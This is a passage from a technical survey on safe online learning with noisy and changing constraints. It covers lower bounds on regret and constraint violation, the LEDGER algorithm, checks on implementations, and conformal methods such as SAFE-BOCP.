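For θ = 0.2 and 1,000 rounds, the expected results of playing one action throughout are:

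| Action | Regret with the noisy sensor | Hard violation with the moving limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.433 | 67 | 67 |
| 0.3 | 200 | 0 |

No learner can have both lower regret and lower expected hard violation than the middle row. Let y = x − 0.5. With the noisy sensor, a round adds −y to the regret. With the moving limit, it adds ½(max(y − θ, 0) + max(y + θ, 0)) to the expected hard violation. If y lies between −θ and θ, the regret plus twice the violation is −y + (y + θ) = θ. Outside that range, the same sum is |y|, which is larger than θ.

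The learner's actions have the same distribution in both cases, so this sum applies to any strategy, however it reacts to the readings. Over T rounds, regret in one case plus twice the hard violation in the other is at least θT. The larger of the two is therefore at least θT/3. Aggarwal sets θ to the smaller of σ and ½, where σ² is the largest noise variance the learner has to allow for. The bound is then at least

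min(σ, 1)·T/6.

A safety margin doesn't remove this bound. In the example, action 0 has a constraint value of at most −0.3 in both cases, so the learner has a safe starting point, but it still can't find out how far from 0 it can safely move.

The random shifts largely cancel in the budget violation, so it is much smaller than the hard violation. Over 1,000 rounds, a learner that plays 0.5 with the moving limit has an expected hard violation of 100 and an expected budget violation of about 8.

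### Knowing the noise helps only so much

The pair above depends on the learner not knowing its sensor's noise. If a designer calibrated the sensor in advance and found Gaussian noise with a known standard deviation σ, that would rule out the second case, where the sensor is exact. Aggarwal shows that even this knowledge doesn't let an algorithm keep both regret and hard violation well below T.

In one example, the constraint value is x − 0.5 + ζ_t, where the shift ζ_t is random. The largest action that is always safe is 0.5 minus the largest possible shift. The learner therefore has to find the largest possible shift, which it can't determine from the average shift.

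In the simplest pair of cases, the shift is always zero in one and is +s or −s with equal probability in the other. The readings have the same mean in both, but their variances are σ² and σ² + s². Suppose σ = 1, s = 0.02 and T = 1,000,000. The variances are then 1 and 1.0004, but the standard error of a variance estimated from a million readings is about 0.0014, so the learner can't reliably tell whether the limit moves.

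Applying Aggarwal's general inequality to this pair gives a lower bound of about 2,500 on regret or hard violation. The confusable shift s shrinks like T^(−1/4), so the bound grows like T^(3/4).

Pairs of distributions that share more moments are harder to tell apart. For example, one distribution has shifts of ±0.887s with equal probability, and the other has shifts of +s and −s with probability 39% each and zero otherwise. They have the same mean, variance and third moment, but different largest shifts. The learner can distinguish them only through the fourth and higher moments, which Gaussian noise obscures more strongly. The shifts can therefore be larger for a given T, and the lower bound grows like T^(7/8).

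Matching the moments up to order 2ν − 1 gives a rate of T^(1 − 1/(4ν)). By taking ν large enough, Aggarwal rules out any algorithm that keeps both regret and hard violation at, say, T^0.99. If ν grows with T, the bound is of order

min(σ, 1)·T·(log log T/log T)².

This does not rule out rates slightly below T, such as T/log T. The proof's constant for the last formula is 1/4,032, so for σ = 1 and a million rounds its value is only about 9, far below the 2,500 from the simplest pair. The last formula therefore describes growth in very long games and gives little guidance for a particular game.

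The noise distribution also matters. If the designer knows the noise is bounded, they can infer the largest shift from the highest readings. Aggarwal notes that his argument for Gaussian noise doesn't simply carry over to this case.

### A fixed constraint with no margin

The third lower bound, which came up earlier in connection with ROGD, keeps the constraint fixed and the gradients exact. The loss is −x on actions from 0 to 1, and the constraint value is one of

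A: ρ(x − 1), which makes every action safe, or B: ρx, which makes only 0 safe.

The two differ by the constant ρ. With ρ = 0.01, the learner earlier needed about 27,000 readings at 0 to tell them apart. Here it no longer has to stay at 0 while it decides, and the question is how much overspending it needs to allow.

Subtracting the known amount ρx from each reading leaves Gaussian noise with mean −ρ in case A and mean 0 in case B, whatever action the learner played. The learner's only task is to tell these two means apart.

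Let Z be the average of 1 − x_t over the T rounds. In case A, each round adds 1 − x_t to the regret, so the expected value of Z is R/T, where R is the expected regret. In case B, each round adds ρx_t to the budget violation, so the expected value of Z is 1 − V/(ρT), where V is the expected violation.

The link between the two is the likelihood ratio J, which is the probability density of all the data in case B divided by that in case A. Averaging J·Z in case A gives the average of Z in case B. For T Gaussian readings, the average of J² in case A is e^(Tρ²/σ²). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, together with Z² ≤ Z, then gives

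1 − V/(ρT) ≤ e^(Tρ²/(2σ²))·√(R/T).

Now suppose an algorithm guarantees an expected budget violation of at most W for every constraint in the class, with W no more than T/2. Choose ρ = 2W/T, so that V is at most half of ρT and the left-hand side is at least ½. Squaring both sides gives

R ≥ (T/4)·e^(−4W²/(σ²T)), or equivalently W ≥ (σ/2)·√(T·log(T/(4R))) when R is below T/4.

For T = 1,000,000 and σ = 1, the regret falls very steeply as the permitted overspend grows:

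| Guaranteed limit on budget violation | Worst-case regret is at least |
|---|---|
| 500 | about 92,000 |
| 1,000 | about 4,600 |
| 1,500 | about 31 |

If the learner's worst-case regret is √T = 1,000, its worst-case budget violation must be at least 1,175. In general, a learner with regret of order √T must have budget violation of order σ√(T log T). If the budget violation is only of order √T, regret must grow in proportion to T.

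The logarithm comes from how accurate the test must be. A learner with √T regret in case A can hold back only about 1/√T of the time, so it needs strong evidence before concluding that it is in case B. With Gaussian noise, an error probability of 1/√T corresponds to a threshold of about √(log T) standard errors. In case B, the learner keeps violating the constraint until the evidence reaches that threshold.

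All the constraint values in case B are zero or positive, so terminal, budget and hard violation are equal there. The bound therefore also applies to terminal violation, which counts only the final total.

### Why a margin gets around this bound

OSOCO and the other safe algorithms for fixed linear constraints achieve √T regret with no violations, even though the values they observe are equally noisy. This doesn't contradict the bound, because they start from an action that satisfies the constraint by a known margin. Case B has no such action. The learner may know that 0 is safe, but 0 lies exactly on the boundary.

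Without a margin, the constraint can be almost flat. In the million-round example with a regret of 1,000, ρ is 0.00235. After a million readings, the standard error of the estimated constant is 0.001. Dividing this by the slope gives an error of 0.43 in the position of the limit, nearly half the range of actions, so the learner can hardly tell which actions are safe.

Now suppose the learner knows that the action 0 has a constraint value of −b or less. If the limit lies between 0 and 1, a linear constraint must rise by at least b over a distance of at most 1, so its slope is at least b. An error of w in the constraint value then moves the estimated limit by at most w/b. After t readings, w is about σ/√t, so the learner stays about σ/(b√t) below the limit. Over T rounds, these distances add up to about 2σ√T/b.

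For b = 0.5, σ = 1 and a million rounds, this bound is 4,000. It reaches a million, the worst possible regret, when b falls to 0.002. As expected, 0.002 is close to the slope in the hard pair. A guarantee that holds for every positive margin can therefore be useless when the margin is very small.

### How LEDGER keeps its balance

LEDGER is Aggarwal's algorithm for controlling budget violation when the learner has neither a margin nor a fixed constraint. It keeps a running balance Q_t of observed overspending and gives the constraint more weight as the balance grows. It doesn't build a pessimistic set, and it can play unsafe actions.

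The learner needs to know T, the noise level σ, the diameter D of the set of possible actions and a bound G on the root-mean-square length of the noisy gradients. Let L = D·G and B = √(L² + σ²). The balance starts at zero, and each round has five steps:

1. Compute the constraint's weight w_t = α(e^(α·Q_{t−1}) − 1) and a step size η_t, which shrinks as rounds and weights accumulate.
2. Play x_t and observe the noisy loss gradient p_t, the noisy constraint gradient q_t and the noisy constraint value y_t.
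3. Take the step x_t − η_t(p_t + w_t·q_t) and move to the nearest possible action. This is x_{t+1}.
4. Truncate y_t to the range from −1/α to 1/α.
5. Set Q_t = max(Q_{t−1} + y_t − r_t, 0), where r_t is a small deduction.

The parameter α is of order √(log T/T). For D = G = σ = 1 and a million rounds, it is about 0.00094.

**The balance adds signed readings.** An algorithm that sees exact values can add up only the positive parts, but with noisy values this would count violations that never happened. If the true value is zero and the noise is Gaussian, the positive part of the reading has a mean of σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ. With σ = 0.1, a learner that stayed exactly at the limit for 1,000 rounds would record about 40 units of violation, while the total of the signed readings would typically be off by about 3. Even when the true value is one standard deviation inside the limit, the positive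 part has a mean of about 0.08σ, so a learner that added up positive parts would move away from safe actions.

The balance resets at zero because a full battery can't store a surplus. Without the reset, 500 rounds of low energy use would let the learner use too much for the next 500 before the constraint received any weight.

The weight grows exponentially with the balance. In the million-round example, it is about 0.0015 at a balance of 1,000, about 0.1 at 5,000 and about 12 at 10,000. The constraint gradient counts as much as the loss gradient at a balance of about 7,400. The learner's steps therefore mostly follow the loss gradient while the overspend is small, but a large overspend quickly dominates them.

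**Truncation limits the effect of one reading.** It ensures that a reading multiplies the exponential weight e^(αQ) by at most e, whereas a single extreme error could otherwise multiply it by a huge factor. In the example the cut-off is about 1,060, so ordinary Gaussian readings never reach it. Truncation matters for sensors that occasionally make very large errors, and it is why LEDGER needs only a bound on the variance.

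The weight and the step size depend only on earlier rounds. If the learner computed them from the current reading, an error in the value could be correlated with an error in the gradient, and the errors would no longer average out. The deduction r_t compensates for the bias from truncation and for the smaller steps that large weights require.

### What LEDGER guarantees

The proof follows a quantity that Aggarwal calls the potential, Φ(Q) = e^(αQ) − αQ − 1. Its slope at the current balance is exactly the weight w_t. The usual analysis of gradient descent bounds the regret plus the weighted overspend Σ w_t·v_t. The same weighted overspend also limits how much the potential can grow. Adding the two inequalities cancels it and, with the deductions covering the remaining costs, leaves

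expected regret + expected potential ≤ 4L√T + a term of order log T.

The potential is never negative, so this bounds the regret. Regret also can't be lower than −L·T, so the expected potential is at most of order T. Since the potential is exponential in the balance, the balance is at most of order log T/α, which is √(T log T). The potential has zero slope at a balance of zero, so the resets do not add a large term of their own.

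To pass from the balance to the true overspend, Aggarwal adds back the deductions, the truncated amounts and the accumulated noise. The two guarantees are

expected regret ≤ 4L√T + 1/32 + 11.9·Λ, and

expected budget violation of order √(T log T),

where Λ = log((T + 1)(4 + 10L)T). The adversary may react to the learner's actions, and the errors in the three signals may depend on each other. If T is unknown, restarting on blocks of length 1, 2, 4 and so on keeps both rates.

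The growth rate of the budget violation matches the lower bound for learners with √T regret, but the constants are large. Aggarwal evaluates the proved bounds for D = G = σ = 1:

| Rounds | Bound on regret | Bound on budget violation | Largest possible budget violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 520 | 11,282 | 10,000 |
| 100,000 | about 1,570 | 38,072 | 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | about 4,360 | 130,408 | 1,000,000 |

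The budget guarantee gives no information before round 12,607. At a million rounds, it is about 140 times the corresponding lower bound of 929 on the larger of regret and budget violation. These are bounds on expected values, not measurements of LEDGER's performance, and Aggarwal warns against treating them as safety certificates at moderate horizons.

With more noise, the guarantee takes more rounds to become informative, about 190,000 when σ = 8. If the designer overestimates σ, the guarantee is weaker but still valid. If they underestimate it, the guarantee may not hold.

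OSOCO is the better choice for the running example, which has a fixed constraint and a margin. LEDGER suits a system whose limit changes and that can make up for exceeding it by using less later, such as a data centre that draws on a battery and measures its consumption with an imprecise meter.

### Exact readings of a changing constraint

Hard violation is difficult to control because the readings are noisy, not just because the constraint changes. Suppose the limit moves as in the first lower bound, with θ = 0.2, and the learner knows that its readings are exact. It plays 0.5 until it reads +0.2. Since it also knows the slope, it can work out that round's constraint exactly from this reading, and it plays 0.3 from then on. Its total hard violation is 0.2, however long the game lasts.

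The same idea works for general convex constraints that an adversary reveals after each action. *Lower Bound on the Cumulative Constrained Violation for the OGD+Projection algorithm* (2026), a preprint, uses the set of actions that satisfy every constraint revealed so far. This set can only shrink, but it always contains the benchmark action used to measure regret, so the learner can move into the set without ruling out that action. With noisy values, the learner can't construct the set, because a reading of +0.05 may come from a safe action.

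That benchmark is essential because no algorithm can always keep both regret and violation sublinear if the comparison action has to satisfy changing constraints only on average. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* attributes this result to Mannor and colleagues (2009). *Optimal Anytime Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (2025) describes how it led later researchers to require that the comparison action be safe in every round.

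With that requirement and exact feedback, the rates have improved steadily. Guo and colleagues reached √T regret with T^(3/4) hard violation in 2022. Sinha and Vaze (2024), in *Optimal Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints*, reduced the violation to √T up to logarithmic factors. Their method adds the constraint to the loss with a weight that grows exponentially with the accumulated violation, and LEDGER adapts this method to noisy values. Sarkar and Sinha (2026) removed the logarithm for problems of fixed dimension by projecting onto the shrinking set.

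These methods also need a way to return to the known set of possible actions. *BAGEL* (Lu, Pedramfar and colleagues, 2025, preprint) replaces exact projection with a routine that either confirms that a point is in the set or gives a plane that separates the point from the set. It keeps √T regret and √T·log T hard violation, and the number of calls to the routine is almost proportional to T.

The table covers fixed problem sizes and leaves out constants. The entries for Sarkar and Sinha and for Hamoud, Usmanova and Levy (2025) follow Aggarwal's account of their results.

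| Work | Signal and main condition | Regret | Violation | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinha and Vaze | exact; arbitrary changes | √T | hard: √T·log T | published at NeurIPS |
| Sarkar and Sinha | exact; arbitrary changes | √T | hard: √T | preprint |
| Hamoud, Usmanova and Levy | exact; slow changes and a margin in every round | bounded against a moving benchmark | none | published at AISTATS |
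| Aggarwal (LEDGER) | noisy; arbitrary changes | √T | budget: √(T log T) | preprint |

Only Hamoud, Usmanova and Levy guarantee safety in every round, which is plausible under their conditions. If the constraint value at any action can rise by at most 0.01 per round, an action whose last revealed value was −0.01 or less is certain to be safe in the next round. A sensor error of 0.1 would remove that certainty, and averaging readings over many rounds would help only if the constraint barely changed during those rounds.

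Exact feedback also lets a learner accept more regret in return for less constraint violation. *Beyond Õ(√T) Constraint Violation for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints* (Sinha and Vaze, 2025) studies a learner that spreads its choice over finitely many options. By accepting regret of order T^(3/4), the learner can reduce its hard violation to order T^(1/4), up to logarithms. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, these are about 32,000 and 32. Aggarwal's lower bound for Gaussian noise rules out this exchange in general when the values are noisy, because both rates are well below T.

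Seeing the constraint only at the action played is a smaller obstacle. Aggarwal points out that earlier work on changing constraints with bandit feedback assumes exact values, so the learner only has to estimate the gradients.

### Changing constraints in bandits with finitely many options

A learner that chooses among finitely many options can tolerate noisy and changing constraints if the changes are limited and the violation measure is weaker. *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs*, listed in Aggarwal's references as a 2026 paper at the peer-reviewed Conference on Learning Theory, measures the changes by a number C. C is the total distance, over all rounds, between the options' average constraint values and a fixed set of reference values. If one option's average differs from its reference value by 0.1 in each of 1,000 rounds and nothing else changes, C is at most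 100.

Full feedback covers the sampled values of every option, not only the chosen one. Up to logarithms, and with high probability, the bounds are:

| Feedback on the constraint | Regret | Positive violation |
|---|---|---|
| Full | √T + C | √T + C |
| Bandit | √T + C√T | √T + C |

For T = 1,000,000 rounds and C = 100, the regret bounds, ignoring constants, are 1,100 with full feedback and 101,000 with bandit feedback. Once C reaches √T = 1,000, the bandit bound is no better than the trivial one, while the full-feedback bound is still only 2,000.

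The bandit algorithm has to try every option during an initial exploration phase of about T^β rounds. If all the changes fall in that phase, they can distort its estimates by about C/T^β, and using those estimates for T rounds adds regret of order C·T^(1−β). With β = ½, this is the C√T in the table. A designer who expects larger changes can lengthen the exploration phase by raising β. For C = 1,000, raising β from ½ to ¾ lowers the regret bound from about a million to about 63,000 but raises the violation bound from 2,000 to about 33,000.

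These results don't contradict the linear lower bound on hard violation, because the paper takes the average constraint value of the learner's randomised strategy in each round before adding up the positive parts. In the example with the moving limit, the action 0.5 has an average constraint value of zero in every round, so its positive violation is zero, although it breaks the constraint in half the rounds. If the sum used the positive parts of the sampled constraint values instead, even the best strategy's violation could grow in proportion to T.

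The paper also assumes that some strategy satisfies the average constraints in every round by a margin ρ. Earlier algorithms for arbitrarily changing constraints used this margin to set a weaker benchmark, comparing the learner with only a fraction ρ/(1 + ρ) of the best achievable reward. With a margin of 0.1, that fraction is 9%, so a learner could meet the guarantee and still miss most of the available reward. The bounds in terms of C use the full best achievable reward as the benchmark and are much more useful when the constraint changes only a little.

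## Testing an implementation against its guarantee

A safety theorem covers a real system only if the system meets the theorem's assumptions, and the learner's own log can look normal when it doesn't. A designer can check the assumptions in this order, before the learner leaves its starting set:

1. Does the sensor deliver the signal that the theorem assumes?
2. Are the constants for noise and curvature valid?
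3. Is the starting action strictly safe, by at least the stated margin?
4. Does the theorem promise safety in every round, in expectation or only in total?

Five errors are common:

| Error | Symptom | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy readings go into a method for exact values | the learner cannot certify the action it is playing | repeat one safe action and compare the readings |
| Noise level set too low | readings scatter more widely around the fitted constraint than the assumed noise allows | compare the spread of repeated readings with the assumed level |
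| Smoothness constant set too low | a new value lies above the upper bound from the previous round | make small moves well inside the safe set and compute the curvature |
| Random constraint treated as measurement error | often none in the readings | read the constraint with two independent sensors in the same round |
| Average violation reported as per-round safety | signed totals or averages over runs, with no count of unsafe rounds | recompute the violations from each run's raw values |

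### The signal

An exact sensor gives the same reading every time the learner repeats an action, but so does a display that rounds to the nearest 0.1, which can be wrong by up to 0.05. To check that a sensor is exact, the designer therefore also needs a reading at an action whose constraint value is known from another source.

Near the boundary, noise can make a constraint reading positive, which leaves ROGD with no certified action. Code that replaces such a reading with zero without reporting it prevents this failure but does not remove the measurement error.

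Randomness in the constraint is harder to detect. If the slope a varies between rounds, the readings spread out more at larger actions, which ordinary sensor noise doesn't cause. But if the limit shifts up and down, the spread is the same at every action, as it is with sensor noise, and no number of single readings can tell the two cases apart. Aggarwal's lower bound uses such a pair of cases.

A second sensor can help distinguish a moving limit from sensor error. Suppose the limit shifts with a standard deviation of 0.2 and each sensor adds its own error of 0.1. When an action is repeated, the two sensors' readings have a correlation of 0.8, compared with zero if the limit is fixed. About 30 rounds are enough to see the difference, provided the sensors don't share a source of error such as a power supply. If the limit moves, OSOCO's guarantee covers only the expected constraint value in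 each round.

### The constants

Suppose the sensor in the running example has Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.3, but the designer enters 0.1. For a nominal one-sided 97.5% bound on a, the learner adds 1.96 assumed standard errors to its estimate. That is only 1.96 × 0.1/0.3 ≈ 0.65 true standard errors, so the bound falls below the true a about 26% of the time instead of 2.5%.

After 100 plays at 0.5, the learner computes a standard error of 0.02, but the true figure is 0.06. If the estimate is one true standard error too low, at 0.94, the learner certifies actions up to 1/(0.94 + 0.039) ≈ 1.02 and breaks the constraint. With the correct noise level, it would have certified actions only up to 0.95. After 10,000 plays, both standard errors are ten times smaller, so the overshoots are smaller, but the bound still fails 26% of the time at any single check.

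Thirty repeated readings at a safe action are enough to detect an error of this size. If the noise were 0.1, the standard deviation of the readings would exceed 0.126 only 2.5% of the time. With noise of 0.3, it would usually lie between 0.22 and 0.38. For Gaussian noise, multiplying the observed standard deviation by about 1.3 gives a 95% upper limit on the noise, which is a better value to enter than the observed one.

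The constant ρ in OSOCO's theorem limits the tails of the noise as well as its spread. For example, a sensor that is exact in 99% of rounds and wrong by +1 or −1 in the rest has a standard deviation of 0.1, but its smallest valid ρ is about 0.31. About three in four sets of thirty readings from this sensor would contain no errors. If a designer knows that zero-mean errors never exceed some size, that size is a valid ρ, though it is often larger than necessary.

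A wrong smoothness constant can show up before the learner violates the constraint. In the curved example, g(x) = x² − 1, suppose the designer enters L = 1.5 when the true curvature is 2. The learner plays 0, observes a value of −1 and a slope of 0, and computes an upper bound of −1 + 0.75 × 0.2² = −0.97 for the action 0.2. When it plays 0.2, it observes −0.96, which exceeds the bound and reveals the error far inside the safe set. The same readings give the curvature as 2 × 0.04/0.2² = 2. If the learner had instead jumped to 1.15, the farthest action it could certify, the error would have shown up as a constraint violation.

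This comparison takes little enough compute to run in every round, and an implementation should stop if the comparison fails. But it covers only the stretch between the two actions, so it won't detect that the constraint bends more sharply farther out until the learner gets there.

### The start and the claim

OSOCO assumes that the load A·x is zero at the action 0, and that the learner knows the limit. A constant sensor offset breaks this without any obvious symptom. If every reading of the load in the running example is 0.1 too low, a learner that plays near 1 will estimate a as roughly 0.9 and certify actions up to 1.11. Readings at 0 don't depend on a, so they are a good way to check for an offset. With noise of 0.3, the average of 100 readings there has a standard error of 0.03, so an offset of 0.1 is easy to detect. The same readings show whether the margin is as large as the designer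 thinks.

An average over runs can hide a failure. Suppose that in one round, 29 of 30 runs have a constraint value of −0.05 and one violates the constraint at +0.5. The average is about −0.03, so a plot of averages makes the learner look safe. To support a claim of per-round safety, a report should give the share of runs with any violation and the largest constraint value in any round. In a simulation, both should come from the true constraint function, not the noisy readings.

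### The published simulations

Hutchinson and colleagues tested OSOCO in simulation, and Hutchinson and Alizadeh did the same for ROGD and MP-ROGD. None of the tests is reported as using more than two dimensions. DPP, one of the baselines, limits only the signed total of the constraint values.

| Test | Problem | Longest horizon | Baselines | Regret | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSOCO | quadratic losses, one linear constraint, 30 trials | not listed with the settings | DPP with two settings, SO-PGD | second lowest, after standard DPP | none with a fixed limit; none on average with a random one |
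| ROGD, fixed loss | linear loss, disc | 100 | none | no figure, only a plot of the path | actions stay inside the disc |
| ROGD, changing losses | linear losses, ten random discs | 50,000 | gradient descent that knows the constraint | average appears to fall to zero for both | no count |
| ROGD, changing constraint | rotating linear loss, growing disc | 30,000 | gradient descent that knows the constraint | average appears to fall to zero for both | no count |
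| MP-ROGD, linear losses | ten random discs | 50,000 | multi-point gradient descent that knows the constraint | clearly higher than the baseline | no count |
| MP-ROGD, quadratic losses | ten random ellipses | 50,000 | ROGD | higher than the baseline | no count |

In the OSOCO test, standard DPP had the lowest regret but sizeable constraint violations. When Hutchinson and colleagues tuned it to keep violations very small, its regret became substantial.

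The test is weak evidence that OSOCO learns a constraint safely. The paper gives the constraint in two forms, −x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0.8 and −x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.8. Only the first fits the results, because under the second the action that minimizes the losses, near (−0.5, −0.5), would be well inside the safe set, and DPP would probably not violate the constraint. Under the first, the best safe action is about (−0.4, −0.4), which is 0.566 from the origin. The learner knows in advance that the constraint vector has length at most √2, so it can certify that every action within 0.8/√2, also 0.566, of the origin is safe. A learner that never observed the constraint could therefore stay within that distance and still reach the best safe action.

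The test would also have missed an understated noise level. Read literally, the settings give the noise a variance of 0.01, and so a standard deviation of 0.1, but the confidence radius uses a standard deviation of 0.01. If the code did this, the learner assumed a tenth of the true noise. The error would hardly have mattered, because the radius is about 2.9, which is about 29 standard errors even at the higher noise, and nearly all of it is the allowance for regularisation.

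For ROGD and MP-ROGD, the missing counts matter less than they seem to, because the theorems rule out every violation when the values are exact and the constants are valid. A violation in these simulations would therefore point to a bug in the code. The quadratic test of MP-ROGD is the only one of the six whose constraint curves more in one direction than in another. Its printed formula makes the constraint value positive at every action, so no action would be safe. A missing minus sign explains this, since restoring it gives the margin that Hutchinson and Alizadeh state.

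In the linear test of MP-ROGD, the algorithm is given a margin that is too large. The disc's centre lies 0.2 from the starting action 0, and its radius is between 0.3 and 0.8. For the smallest disc, with a scale factor of 1, the true margin is 0.3² − 0.2² = 0.05, but the algorithm is given 0.3² = 0.09. The printed rule for measurement spacing happens to allow only half the spacing that the theorem allows at this margin, which is just enough to offset the error. A designer who copied the margin but took the spacing from the theorem would measure too far apart.

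### How much a clean record is worth

Thirty independent runs without a violation don't rule out a substantial failure rate. If 9.5% of all runs contained a violation, thirty runs would still all be clean 5% of the time. With 100 runs, the corresponding violation rate is 3%. OSOCO's theorem with δ = 0.01 allows a failure in at most 2% of runs, and supporting that bound with 95% confidence takes 149 clean runs. Rounds within a run don't count as separate trials, because one bad estimate can affect many of them.

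Those percentages also apply only to the simulated problem, since the same type of algorithm can violate constraints on one system and not on another. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (2025) reports no violations in 100 runs per experiment for its own method and a version of SafeOpt, but notes that earlier work had found violations with algorithms of that type.

The timing of violations also matters. In *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes* (2024), they occurred mainly while the algorithm was expanding its safe set. A long later phase with few violations lowers the average rate without making the expansion any safer. The paper recommends combining its algorithm with physical interlocks and emergency shutdowns on safety-critical hardware.

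Small simulations are still useful for catching coding errors, comparing algorithms on equal terms and showing whether regret is far below a loose bound. To test safety, a designer should choose a problem whose best action lies outside the initially certified set, then repeat the runs with a noise level or curvature that differs from what the algorithm assumes. The monitoring code should detect this mismatch.

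### Controlling the rate of unsafe trials without a trusted model

Sometimes no constant passes these checks. SafeOpt, for example, needs a bound on how irregular the constraint function is, relative to the statistical model the designer has chosen, and the designer rarely knows one. In *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023) allow some unsafe trials. Their method, SAFE-BOCP, keeps the share of unsafe trials at or below a chosen level α, whatever the constraint looks like. It uses online conformal prediction, which widens or narrows a model's error band according to how often it has recently been wrong.

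Both methods model the constraint with a Gaussian process. The learner treats an action as safe if the predicted value plus β standard deviations is at most zero, or if the action belongs to the known safe set. SafeOpt computes β from the assumed bound. SAFE-BOCP sets it from a running score Δ:

Δ_{t+1} = Δ_t + η(e_t − α′).

Here e_t is 1 if trial t was unsafe and 0 otherwise, η is a step size, and α′ is an internal target slightly below α. As Δ rises from 0 to 1, β rises from 0 to infinity. Once Δ reaches 1, the learner plays only actions from the known safe set, and each safe trial lowers Δ.

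With 50 trials, α = 0.3, η = 2 and a starting score of 0, α′ is about 0.28. One unsafe trial raises the score to 1.45 and forces the learner back to the known safe set. A safe trial there lowers the score to 0.90, which gives β = 1.6, and a second safe trial lowers it to 0.35, which gives β = 0.45.

The proof needs no property of the constraint or of the Gaussian process. An unsafe trial can happen only while Δ is below 1, and it adds at most η(1 − α′), so the score can never exceed 1 + η(1 − α′). But the score is also η times the number of unsafe trials so far, minus η·α′ for each trial, plus its starting value. A limit on the score is therefore a limit on the number of unsafe trials, and the formula

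α′ = (Tα − 1 − (1 − Δ₁)/η)/(T − 1)

makes that limit αT.

Zhang and colleagues state the result for every α above zero, but their argument holds only if α′ is at least zero. With η = 2 and Δ₁ = 0, this means that αT must be at least 1.5, so a limit of 1% unsafe trials requires at least 150 trials. In a run of 20 trials with α = 0.04, a single unsafe trial exceeds the limit because it makes the unsafe rate 5%, and the method doesn't prevent the first trial from being unsafe.

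### Noiseless and noisy measurements

SAFE-BOCP is designed to keep the share of unsafe trials at or below α. If the learner sees exact constraint values, it can identify every unsafe trial, and this limit holds in every run. Noise can make an unsafe trial look safe, so with noisy values SAFE-BOCP counts a trial as unsafe unless its reading is below zero by at least a threshold ω. The limit then holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

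For 25 trials and δ = 0.1, the probability that noise makes an unsafe value look safe must be at most 0.42% in each trial. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1, this requires ω ≈ 0.26. In the running example, the action 0.9 is safe, with a true value of −0.1, but 95% of its readings would count as violations. The learner can therefore visit the region near the limit only occasionally.

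The noisy version requires a trusted model of the sensor, though not of the constraint. The errors must be independent from trial to trial, and the designer must know an upper bound on how often they are large. Zhang and colleagues show how to estimate that bound from samples of the noise. For a run of 25 trials, the estimate must be accurate to within the 0.42%, which by their inequality takes about 85,000 samples at 95% confidence.

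### Why this is weaker than per-round safety

SAFE-BOCP limits the number of unsafe trials but not how unsafe each one is. In the running example, the actions 1.01 and 2 each count as one unsafe trial. With α = 10%, a run of 1,000 trials may contain 100 unsafe ones, and they may come close together. When the score is at or below zero, β is zero, and the learner accepts actions that have a 50% probability of being safe under its model. The theorems also don't cover regret.

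Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how far the designer trusts the model. In a synthetic test with 20 trials and a correct model, SafeOpt had no violations and reached about 83% of the best possible value. SAFE-BOCP, which was allowed 10% unsafe trials, reached 84.5%, about 1.5 percentage points more.

With a wrong model and 50 trials, however, SafeOpt's violation rate stayed above 30% for much of the run, although its target was zero. SAFE-BOCP kept its rate within its 30% limit throughout and reached 97.5% of the best value by trial 20, while SafeOpt levelled off at 94.5%.

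Zhang and colleagues also tried both methods on film recommendations, where a rating below 4 counted as unsafe, and on a simulated chemical reaction with noisy measurements. SAFE-BOCP met its target on both. SafeOpt missed its target on the films, and met it on the reaction only when the noise was large, because more noise widens its error band.

In *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies*, Avery, Castro da Silva and Jensen (2026) present a later test and extend the method to constraints that nobody can measure, such as a requirement that a new drug do no worse for a patient than the standard treatment would have done. They use earlier data on the standard treatment to compute an upper bound on the missing outcome. This bound fails with a small, chosen probability, so they lower the permitted violation rate to allow for those failures. The earlier data must resemble the new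 cases, or the designer must reweight the data until they do.

Avery and colleagues report that violations stayed within the chosen rate on the film and chemical problems. Zhang and colleagues used the same two problems, so the results support the extension but add little evidence about how the original method behaves on other systems.
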